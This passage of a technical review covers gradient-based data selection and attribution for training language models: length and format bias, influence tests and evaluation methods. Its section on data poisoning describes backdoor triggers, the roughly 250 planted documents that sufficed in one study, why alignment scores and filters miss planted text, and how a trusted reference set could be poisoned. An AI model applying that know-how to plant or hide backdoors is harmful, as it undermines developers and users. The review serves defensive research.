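The short text scores 25 times higher with the averaged inner product and five times higher with the cosine. Some preference for short texts is reasonable when the training budget is counted in tokens, but it can promote fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues used cosines to find the Wikipedia sentences behind a model's factual knowledge. About 22% of the top results were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the rescaling to unit length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence.

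In *GradAlign*, selecting problems by cosine gave higher test accuracy than selecting by inner product in reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards. The model attempted mathematics problems, and a judge model rewarded correct answers. For half of the problems, the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with coin tosses. The cosine also separated the clean problems from the corrupted ones more clearly at several stages of training. A gradient based on coin tosses points in a more or less random direction, so its cosine with the reference gradient is usually close to zero, but its inner product can be large by chance if the gradient is long.

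When problems were selected by cosine, corrupted ones made up 17.8% of the selection at the start and 29.9% after 100 steps, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The comparison may not apply to pretraining, because the reinforcement-learning method rescales the rewards for each problem. This changes the length of the gradient but, for right-or-wrong rewards, not its expected direction, so length is less informative than in ordinary next-token prediction.

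Fan and Jaggi keep the inner product in DAiSy. Ranking the scores limits the effect of outliers but doesn't correct their order, so a document with an unusually large gradient can still rank first, or last if it conflicts with the reference set.

### Answer format and subject matter

Even when length has no effect, a gradient's direction may reflect the form of a text more than its subject. Form and subject are hard to separate in ordinary benchmarks. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple-choice, so a score that matches facts and a score that matches multiple-choice layouts would select much the same data. The LESS paper, which describes a fine-tuning method that adds up gradient scores from several checkpoints, states that the method's signal "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the necessary reasoning.

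Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested this by varying format and task independently. They took questions from five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of program code). They then wrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

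- Two formats ask for a binary judgement, either True/False or Yes/No.
- Four ask for a choice among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- One asks for the answer in JSON, a structured text format used by software.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on only the answer tokens. They left out the parameters that store the vocabulary so that two datasets would not look similar just because their answers used the same letters. They averaged the cosine between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

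As in Wang and Kanamori's measurements, noise pulls that average towards zero. To correct for it, Kim and colleagues measured the average cosine between different examples within each dataset, $c_A$ and $c_B$, and calculated

$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\text{average cosine between datasets } A \text{ and } B}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

If the within-dataset averages were 0.04 and 0.09, for instance, a raw cosine of 0.024 between the datasets would become $0.024/0.06 = 0.4$.

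Gradients from different benchmarks with the same format had a corrected cosine near 0.4. When the same benchmark appeared in two different format classes, the cosine was near zero, about the same as for datasets that shared neither task nor format class. For example, the gradients of arithmetic questions answered with a letter were similar to those of general-knowledge questions answered with a letter, but not to those of arithmetic questions answered in JSON.

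The order held for all eight models in the main comparison, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters and came from four families. It also held at ten checkpoints of OLMo's pretraining, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and at each stage of its later fine-tuning. Ten checkpoints of another model, Pythia, showed the same order. So the effect is not specific to one model or to models trained to chat.

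However, the design probably favours format. When the answer is the single letter B, the gradient can mostly just train the model to produce a letter in that position. The corrected cosine also describes the average gradient direction of a dataset, so it would hardly show whether two questions about photosynthesis have more similar gradients than two unrelated science questions.

### What LESS selected

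Kim and colleagues also examined the data released with LESS. For each of three target benchmarks, LESS selected the top 5% of a pool of 270,679 instructions and answers, none of which came from the targets. Each answer's format was labelled by rules that agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection | Implied share of the selection |
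|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH (reasoning) | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Each selection favoured the target's own format, and the pattern was stable across three repetitions. The BBH figure depends on how examples are labelled, and fell from 2.4 to 1.7 when Kim and colleagues counted every example from a source of worked reasoning as step-by-step.

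Format clearly affected selection but didn't guarantee it. LESS kept 5% of the pool overall and, by these figures, about 18% of the examples in MMLU's format, where the answer is a letter. The selection may favor short answers in general, since long answers fell from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the MMLU selection.

Kim and colleagues stress that this refutes an interpretation of the scores, not LESS's measured gains. Training on answers in a benchmark's format often raises the benchmark score. But a developer who wants better reasoning may end up with a model that has mostly practiced the answer format, and the gain may disappear when the same questions are asked in another form.

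The experiments also use fine-tuning examples, in which only the answer contributes to the loss. In pretraining, every token of a page contributes, and most pages have no answer format. The closest equivalent in pretraining is the mismatch between quiz questions and web pages. Wang and colleagues gave this mismatch as their reason for building OPUS's reference set from web documents, and Kim's results make that reason more plausible.

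Fan and Jaggi found that, in pretraining, DAiSy beat embedding similarity at every candidate window on three benchmarks that had supplied no reference questions. They take this as a sign that gradients capture a deeper semantic affinity than embeddings do. The result suggests that gradients add useful information, but we can't tell from benchmark scores whether that information concerns meaning or form.

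### Searching for evidence that has been removed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested more directly whether influence scores respond to content. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with all sentences that had a certain property removed. If only the first model could handle the property, it had presumably learned to do so from the removed sentences, so a good influence score should rank those sentences highly.

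They tested four grammatical properties:

- Reflexive pronouns must agree with the subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself").
- Words like "anymore" need a negation or a similar context ("I'm not playing anymore").
- Only some quantifiers can follow "there are" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars").
- "Which" must stay next to its noun in a question ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?").

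The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The table gives results for the largest corpus. The first two columns of figures show how often the models preferred the correct sentence, where guessing would score 50%. For test sentences that only the full model got right, the last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that had the property.

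| Property | Full model (%) | Model after removal (%) | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with quantifiers | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Which" and its noun | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of the loss, was best on all four properties. Gradient similarity, the closest of the three methods to a plain alignment score, was worst on three properties. On the last property it did more than twice as well as TrackStar, although Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest.

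From the smallest training corpus to the largest, the number of K-FAC's top results with the property fell by 39% for reflexives and rose by 16% to 33% for the other three. Larger models seem to learn about reflexives from a wider range of sentences.

The scores were less successful at finding facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both entities. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits in the openly licensed corpus, and at most 26% in a separate model's Wikipedia corpus. These rates are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

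The factual test was weaker because removing the sentences had little effect. In the openly licensed corpus, the model trained without them lost 52 facts and gained 30 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a city also removes a tempting wrong answer to other questions. Chance may also have affected the results, because they trained each model once and shuffled the two models' data independently. Some of the 52 facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

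### Keyword search and the contrast score

The baseline was BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For reflexives, 100% of its top ten results were correct. It matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on the other two grammatical properties and on facts. For a property tied to a few fixed words, such as "himself", searching for the word found the training sentences better than computing gradients did.

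The comparison on facts puts BM25 at an unfair disadvantage because all the methods ranked training sentences by a contrast score, the score for the correct statement minus the score for an incorrect one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel, and BM25 effectively searches for "France" alone. BM25 improved substantially when it searched with only the correct statement. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, BM25 beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact.

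The contrast score may also overstate how useful the influence methods are for data selection. A reference set contains good text but no matching bad version of each sentence, so a selection method must work without the contrast. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correct sentence alone was enough to find the relevant sentences for "there are", "which" questions and facts, but that the methods needed the contrast to do this reliably for reflexives and words like "anymore".

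### Indirectly relevant examples

A high-scoring sentence that lacks the property isn't necessarily an error. Most such sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained part of the grammatical pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with "his", which helps the model choose "himself". A model can also learn part of the rule for "anymore" from a sentence that has a negation but no "anymore".

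Sindlinger and colleagues cite experimental support from a parallel study of 15 grammatical patterns by William Dai and others. When Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences that a filter for the pattern had missed, the model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. At least some of the indirect examples had therefore helped the model.

For facts in the Wikipedia corpus, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris that leaves out France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer to questions about cities. A small model may get many facts right this way, by learning which answers are common rather than learning the facts. Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed many single-entity sentences from the corpus but did not count them as hits, so the hit rate for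 facts understates how much of the removed text was found using the scores.

Inaccurate labels also limit the grammatical results. In a hand-checked sample for the "which" property, the filter's precision and recall were both only 62%, so some apparent errors by K-FAC may be errors by the filter.

### How rare text comes to look like noise

Rare kinds of pages may score about the same as garbage even if the reference set includes a few of them. Suppose a model has three parameters and the reference set has 100 pages, 99 in standard English, each with gradient $(1, 0, 0)$, and one in a regional dialect with gradient $(0, 1, 0)$. The reference gradient is their average, $(0.99, 0.01, 0)$.

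| Candidate | Gradient | Score, 1 dialect page in 100 | Score, 10 dialect pages in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English page | (1, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Dialect page | (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Garbled page | (0.02, 0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.018 |

With one dialect page in the reference set, the garbled page outranks the dialect page because the garbled text happens to overlap slightly with standard English. With ten dialect pages in the set, the dialect page outranks the garbled one but still scores far below every standard page. A rule that keeps only the top quarter of candidates would discard the dialect page whenever there were enough standard pages to fill that quarter.

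The example is exaggerated, because a real dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard language. A dialect page with the gradient $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ would score about 0.50 in the first case, well above the garbled page but half the score of a standard page.

Fan and Jaggi measured harm of this kind for whole languages when their selection drifted towards Chinese. In one *GradAlign* experiment, by contrast, rarity in the training pool did not prevent gradient selection from favouring material that the reference set represented. Countdown, a number puzzle, made up only 11.8% of the candidate problems but the entire reference set. Gradient selection raised its share to 92.9% at the start and 62.1% after 50 steps. The model then solved 34.0% of the test puzzles, against 10.4% with random selection.

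The same arithmetic could plausibly harm dialects and minority topics within one language, but none of these experiments measured that. Bach and colleagues conclude that discarding examples with long gradients raises "no fairness concern" because the filter removes mismatched formats rather than particular content. Their audit can't support that conclusion because it recorded gradient length, loss, answer length and type of task, but not dialect, subject or the groups of people mentioned. Text in a dialect that the model predicts poorly might well have long gradients too, and the filter would then remove it.

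### Hard but correct examples

Discarding difficult examples sometimes helps. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They ranked the pairs by difficulty, measured as the loss of models that had not trained on them. Leaving out the hardest pairs gave better results for four models on two datasets. On one standard test, their method's win rate was 9% to 16% higher than that of ordinary preference tuning.

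When Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, the results did not improve. This rules out most of the labels being wrong, but the pairs could still be a mixture of wrong labels and difficult correct ones, since swapping would fix the wrong labels and spoil the correct ones.

The best share of the data to keep also depended on the model, rising from 64% for one with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Some pairs that harmed the smaller model were therefore useful to the larger one. A developer who reuses one filtered dataset for larger models could discard examples those models could learn from. Gao and colleagues ranked examples by loss, so their results don't show whether gradient scores would reject the same ones.

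## Detecting deliberately planted data

Garbled pages, spam and wrong labels mostly get into training data by accident, but data poisoning is deliberate. Planted text can be fluent and about a harmless subject, so it may pass both a rule against gibberish and a classifier that removes dangerous topics. It can also be extremely rare, and its author may know how developers filter their data.

Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

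### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested developers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training corpus. If an attacker needed 0.1%, for example, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

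They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly scattered planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

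The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. It worked on the largest model even though that model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

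A filter that misses a small share of planted documents may still fail to stop an attack if their number is what matters. Removing 99% of 25,000 planted documents, for example, leaves 250. The same miss rate is acceptable for spam, because the remaining 1% has little effect on the average gradient. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of a typical pretraining corpus. If an attacker altered that share of the data in the largest run, a filter would have to remove about 99.94% of the altered text to leave only 420,000 tokens.

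These were simple backdoors, and the planted documents did not have to get past a filter. A rule against garbled text might well have caught the documents that teach a model to write gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The number of planted documents needed is also not always constant. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share of planted data mattered for a subtler kind of fine-tuning poison. That poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

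### The blind spot in the one-step score

The alignment score predicts only changes in the reference loss. If nothing in the reference set contains the trigger, that loss does not measure what the model does after the trigger. The derivation below shows how this affects the score.

Suppose a share $s$ of a document's tokens teaches the planted behaviour, and the rest is ordinary text. Write $p$ for the average gradient of the planted tokens and $c$ for that of the others. The document's score is then

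$$g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i = (1 - s)\,(g_{\text{ref}} \cdot c) + s\,(g_{\text{ref}} \cdot p)$$

If learning the planted behaviour changes only what the model does after the trigger, $p$ is perpendicular to the reference gradient and the last term is zero. The document's score is then the score of its ordinary text, reduced in proportion to the planted share.

In the example below, the reference gradient is $(2, 1, 0)$, and the third parameter affects only the model's response to the trigger.

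| Document | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful page | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Half useful text, half planted | (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Dull but harmless page | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Planted text only | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Spam page | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | −0.60 |

The half-planted document ranks above the dull page by inner product but well below it by cosine, because the planted part makes the gradient longer without bringing its direction closer to the reference. Cosine therefore offers some protection, but it would penalise a page in a rare dialect in the same way. Strict selection by either score would probably drop the purely planted text, because so many other candidates score above zero.

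Real gradients separate less neatly than this. In an embedding layer, a trigger token that never occurs in the reference set contributes exactly zero to the score, but triggered and ordinary text share most of the model's other parameters. Until the model learns to distinguish them, training it to misbehave after the trigger should also make it slightly more likely to misbehave elsewhere, which would raise the reference loss. Crude planted text might therefore get a negative score early in training and a score near zero later.

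Even an exact measurement of influence could miss planted documents. If developers retrained the whole model without them and measured the change in reference loss, they might find almost none. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this, because their poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. An older defence, RONI, had the same weakness. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), it assumed that a poisoned example must reduce the model's accuracy.

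### Tests against planted data

The closest tests of the clipped alignment score come from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their updates to a server. In a defence called FLTrust, the server computes a trusted update from a small clean dataset. According to *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the server then weights each participant's update by its cosine similarity to the trusted one, setting negative values to zero. It also rescales every update to the length of the trusted one.

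In the original tests, *FLTrust* (2020) needed only 100 trusted examples to bring the success rate of a backdoor attack on a digit classifier close to zero. *FLAIN* (2024) later found much higher success rates against FLTrust: about 48% on pictures of clothing and 35% on handwritten characters, and over 88% in every test on two other image collections. In an experiment with an attack adapted to such defences, *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) found that FLTrust gave the malicious updates more weight than the honest ones, and gave seven of the eleven honest updates no weight.

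The derivation would predict these failures, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) also warns that a backdoor's gradient can point in a legitimately useful direction. However, the failures are only indirect evidence about pretraining, because a participant's update combines many examples and the models were image classifiers.

Attackers can also design examples around gradients. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues made nearly invisible changes to 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left their labels correct. Models trained on the altered collection then misclassified a picture the researchers had chosen in advance. The gradients of the altered pictures resembled the gradient that would teach the model this mistake. Gradients might also help defenders find such pictures. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that the gradients of effective poisoned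 examples become isolated from those of other examples early in training, so a filter can drop them while losing relatively few clean examples. Dropping the examples with the highest loss removed more clean data and still missed effective poisoned examples.

For language models, a recent filter looks at the structure of each gradient and needs no reference set. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, split the gradient of the model's output layer into independent directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread over the 16 strongest. If $q_j$ is the share of the strength in direction $j$, the score is

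$$\frac{-\sum_j q_j \log q_j}{\log 16}$$

The score is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from each one.

In tests on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of backdoor, the filter caught every poisoned example, whether these made up 1% or 90% of the data. It also caught every example from an attack the researchers had designed to evade it. On clean datasets it kept 97% of the examples on average, though only 89% on one of the four. It would be worth losing 3% of a web corpus to remove all the planted text.

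But the filter may partly be detecting long answers. In all of these attacks, the poisoned answers ended with the same added phrase, which made them longer. The output layer's gradient is a sum of one term per token, so it can span only a few directions for a one-word answer but more for a longer one. Detecting length would be useless in pretraining, where nearly every document is long. The filter also sets its threshold at the dip between two peaks in the distribution of scores, and 250 poisoned documents among millions would not produce a visible second peak. Zhao and colleagues say that the filter's use in pretraining needs further study.

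Selecting data for its usefulness can make poisoning worse. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuning experiments in which suppliers adapted their data to the selection method. Some methods concentrated the planted records, while others rejected them. In one case, insecure code's share of the selected data was 6.67 times its share of the original pool. Keeping only records that two dissimilar methods both ranked highly removed all of the insecure code.

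### Tracing known bad behaviour to its source

Planted data is easier to find once developers have seen the bad behaviour, because they can compute a gradient from the bad output and look for training examples whose gradients match it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, trace a bad output to training examples using the model's internal activity instead of its parameters. For each example, they record the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the start of the answer. The gradient indicates how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. They join the two into one vector and rank the training examples by their vectors' cosine similarity to the bad output's vector.

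They fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on datasets with known planted examples, then compared their method with seven variants of parameter-gradient scoring. For a dataset with k planted examples, the table shows what percentage of the k top-ranked examples were planted. The ranges cover the three models.

| Planted data | Share of the dataset | Representation tracing | Best parameter-gradient method |
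|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 97–99 | 24–29 |
| Backdoor with one trigger | 5% | 99.7–99.9 | 5–8 |
| False facts about silver | 10% | 94–98 | 39–53 |
| False facts about Canada | 10% | 88–92 | 34–45 |

For the backdoor, the parameter-gradient methods did little better than the 5% expected from random choice, even though they searched with the bad output itself. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close similarity between the clean and poisoned examples. The result is the most direct sign here that a backdoor's parameter gradient can be faint, although the experiment didn't test scoring against a clean reference set.

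The near-perfect results for representation tracing come from an easy setting. The datasets had at most 5,000 examples, and the share of backdoor examples was about 30,000 times larger than in Souly and colleagues' largest run. The backdoor also used a single fixed trigger in both the poisoned examples and the test prompts, so an investigator who had such a prompt could have tried searching the training data for its unusual words. Tracing would be more useful for behaviour without a fixed phrase to search for, such as the false facts, where it did almost as well.

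Larger searches are possible with parameter gradients. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They used a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model and ran the backward pass through only its last four blocks of layers.

They first tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, to see whether the gradients of that code resembled those of the models' harmful answers on other subjects. When one insecure example was compared with one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model and 86.5% with a Mistral model (chance is 50%). The Qwen result is too weak to single out individual examples.

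Reddy and colleagues removed the fifth of the Tulu 3 data whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe answers. When a small Qwen model was trained on the rest, a standard attack on its safety training succeeded 37% of the time, down from 47.7%. Removing the fifth that a language model judged worst lowered the rate only to 47.3%. Nobody had planted any of this data. It had no trigger and no fixed response, so filters built to find backdoors would have had nothing to detect.

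Tracing needs an example of the bad behaviour, and a well-hidden backdoor may not supply one until after somebody has used it.

### When the reference set is compromised

All defences that rely on trusted data assume that nobody has tampered with it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences for image models with a few bad examples in the trusted set.

One method for detecting poisoned pictures normally caught 99.95% of them, but only 3.11% when one of its 100 trusted pictures was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from a trained model normally cut the attack's success rate to 12.58%, but with eight poisoned pictures in 1,000 the rate was 81.82%. Meta-Weight-Net, a reweighting method that learns its weights from a reference set, was less affected. When 20 of its 100 reference pictures had wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 91.18% to 81.84%, still above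 the 69.99% from ordinary training.

Averaging helps explain why reweighting degrades more gradually. In the three-parameter example, suppose 1% of the reference documents contain only planted text. The reference gradient becomes $(1.98, 0.99, 0.04)$, and the purely planted document's score rises from 0 to 0.16. If the share is 10%, the reference gradient is $(1.8, 0.9, 0.4)$ and the score is 1.6, well above the dull page's 0.9, so the method would favour the planted text.

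A small sample makes this worse. In OPUS, a single planted sequence would supply an eighth of a step's reference gradient. Because OPUS takes its reference documents from the pretraining corpus, text planted on the web could end up in the trusted set. An attacker's choices are not random, so there is little reassurance in the finding that random labelling errors in reference examples can leave the expected gradient direction unchanged.

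Checking the set by hand may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting pictures with altered labels but still missed some. When the pictures had been subtly altered but their labels were left alone, people did about as well as random selection. Several automatic tools did worse than random selection on some attacks.

Meta-Sift searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. It assumes that poisoned examples follow a different pattern from clean ones. On image data, it selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. The assumption is less convincing for pretraining, where clean text is so varied that a split between English and Chinese pages could produce a much higher loss than one between clean and planted documents.

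## How the methods are tested

Researchers test gradient scores in four main ways. They add noise to a dataset and check whether they can use the scores to find it. They remove data, retrain, and check whether the scores predicted the effect. In the other two tests, they train a model on the selected data and measure either its benchmark accuracy or its loss on unseen general text. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

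### Finding noise that the experimenter added

In one test, researchers add bad examples to the data themselves, so they know which ones a method should flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the method flags the 100 lowest-scoring examples, 80 of which have wrong labels. Precision (the share of flagged examples that are bad) and recall (the share of bad examples that are flagged) are both 80%. The test needs little compute and directly measures how well a score separates good examples from bad ones.

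Noise that researchers add on purpose is often easier to find than real noise. It usually comes from one simple process, such as swapping labels at random, and the data around it is fairly clean. Web text contains many kinds of noise at once, and a single page can mix good and bad text. A method may also score well on accuracy after training without finding the noise, as random weights did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

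A score may also pick out the added examples by a feature that has little to do with what makes them bad. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe chat examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and searched for them using other unsafe examples as the reference set. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included toxic requests that the assistant had refused.

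The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 or less for a random one.

| Method | Ordinary chat only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

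One test used unsafe conversations in fine-tuning data. The method that scored best in the easy version lost two fifths of its score in the harder one, because it had relied heavily on what the examples looked like. The gradient methods also relied on this, while the classifier's score hardly changed. The test doesn't measure how much added noise inflates a method's score on web pages, but the same problem could easily arise there.

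### Predicting the effect of removing data

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect directly. Researchers train one model with the example and another without it, then subtract the first model's reference loss from the second's. A positive result means the example helped.

The toy model fits one guess to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The reference set is the number 2, and the loss is half the squared error. When the model is trained on all four numbers, its guess is 4 and its loss on the reference set is 2.

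| Number removed | New guess | New loss | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 3.56 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 2.72 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A good score should rank the four numbers in the same order as the last column. The 1 is more useful than the 2, even though the 2 matches the reference exactly, because the 1 does more to offset the 10.

The randomness of retraining a large model can hide the effect of one page, so Deng and colleagues replayed the original run with a single update changed. Rounding errors and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic remained, but they were minor compared with the errors in the scores.

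The linear datamodelling score removes many examples at once. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict each subset's loss by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

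In the toy model, suppose a method's scores are the leave-one-out effects with their signs reversed, so that a helpful number lowers the predicted loss. Five subsets give these results:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −4.06 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | −3.22 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.50 | 6.125 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.44 | 8 |
| 3 and 10 | 1.28 | 10.125 |

The score depends only on the order of the rows, and the method swaps just the first two, so it scores 0.9. It makes this mistake because it adds up the separate effects of the numbers. The 1 and the 2 each help when the 10 is included, but without it they pull the guess too low.

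Real scores are much lower. The best that Khaddaj and colleagues measured on ImageNet was about 0.21, which they attribute partly to weak methods and partly to the randomness of training, which no method could predict. The test needs hundreds of retrained models, and Jiao and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond fairly small language models. It is also a weak test of filters, because random subsets of a corpus are all much alike, while a filter produces an extreme subset. A method could predict the differences between random subsets well and still choose poor training data.

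### Benchmark accuracy and held-out loss

Training a model on the selected data and measuring its benchmark accuracy is the closest test of what developers care about. But accuracy depends on the sampling rule, the reference set and the training settings as well as on the scores. To isolate the effect of the scores, Jiao and colleagues used the same sampling rule, a form of Boltzmann sampling, for every method.

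One experiment starts from two pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model and trains each for another 200 steps on 100,000 examples selected from FineWeb, with LAMBADA as the reference set. The table gives average accuracy over seven other benchmarks and compute relative to random selection.

| Method | From step 10,000 (%) | From step 30,000 (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
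| BM25 keyword search | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Similarity of internal states | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

Gradient cosine used 11 times the compute and did no better than keyword search. Even the small gains over random selection are doubtful, because the table reports each method at the best of several sampling temperatures, and random selection has no temperature to tune. At some other temperatures, the methods did worse than random selection. But 200 steps is a short test, and Jiao and colleagues point out that methods that adapt to the model as it changes could gain more over a long run.

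The same team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three benchmarks, and on each, gradient cosine and LESS both scored below the average of three random selections. The gradient methods did best at tracing facts. The team changed names in the supporting texts (such as Microsoft to Google) so that matching words would no longer reveal the source. With Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 results for gradient cosine contained 62.6% of the relevant texts, twice as many as for keyword search. However, comparing the model's internal states found 62.5% without computing gradients.

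Held-out loss on general text is a steadier measure than accuracy because every token contributes to it, and it can reveal damage that doesn't show up on the target benchmarks. If the held-out text is ordinary web text, though, some of it is spam, and a model trained on less spam will predict that spam less well. Part of a rise in this loss is therefore harmless. Separate losses for encyclopedias, forums, code and other kinds of text would show which kinds the model had become worse at predicting.

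### Equal tokens or equal compute

If selecting data makes each training step take 50% more compute, 300 steps with selection use as much compute as 450 ordinary steps. An equal-token comparison gives both methods 300 steps. It shows whether the selected text is better, which matters most when good text is scarce. An equal-compute comparison gives uniform sampling 450 steps, to show whether selection is worth doing when compute is the limit.

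*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods that promised faster training of language models. Two select data, two are optimisers, and two skip or copy layers of the network. Each method got a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours. The paper measured time as the number of training steps multiplied by the time per step on one reference machine, so that runs on different machines could be compared. With the 24-hour budget, no method clearly beat ordinary training on downstream tasks.

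The two selection methods used loss rather than gradients. Selective backprop favours examples with a high loss. RHO loss subtracts the loss of a small model trained on held-out data, to avoid examples that are hard only because they are noisy. The table gives results for a BERT model with 120 million parameters trained on C4. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

| Method | Loss, 24 hours | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 24 hours | Loss, selection free | GLUE, selection free |
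|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.10 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 2.21 | 77.8 |
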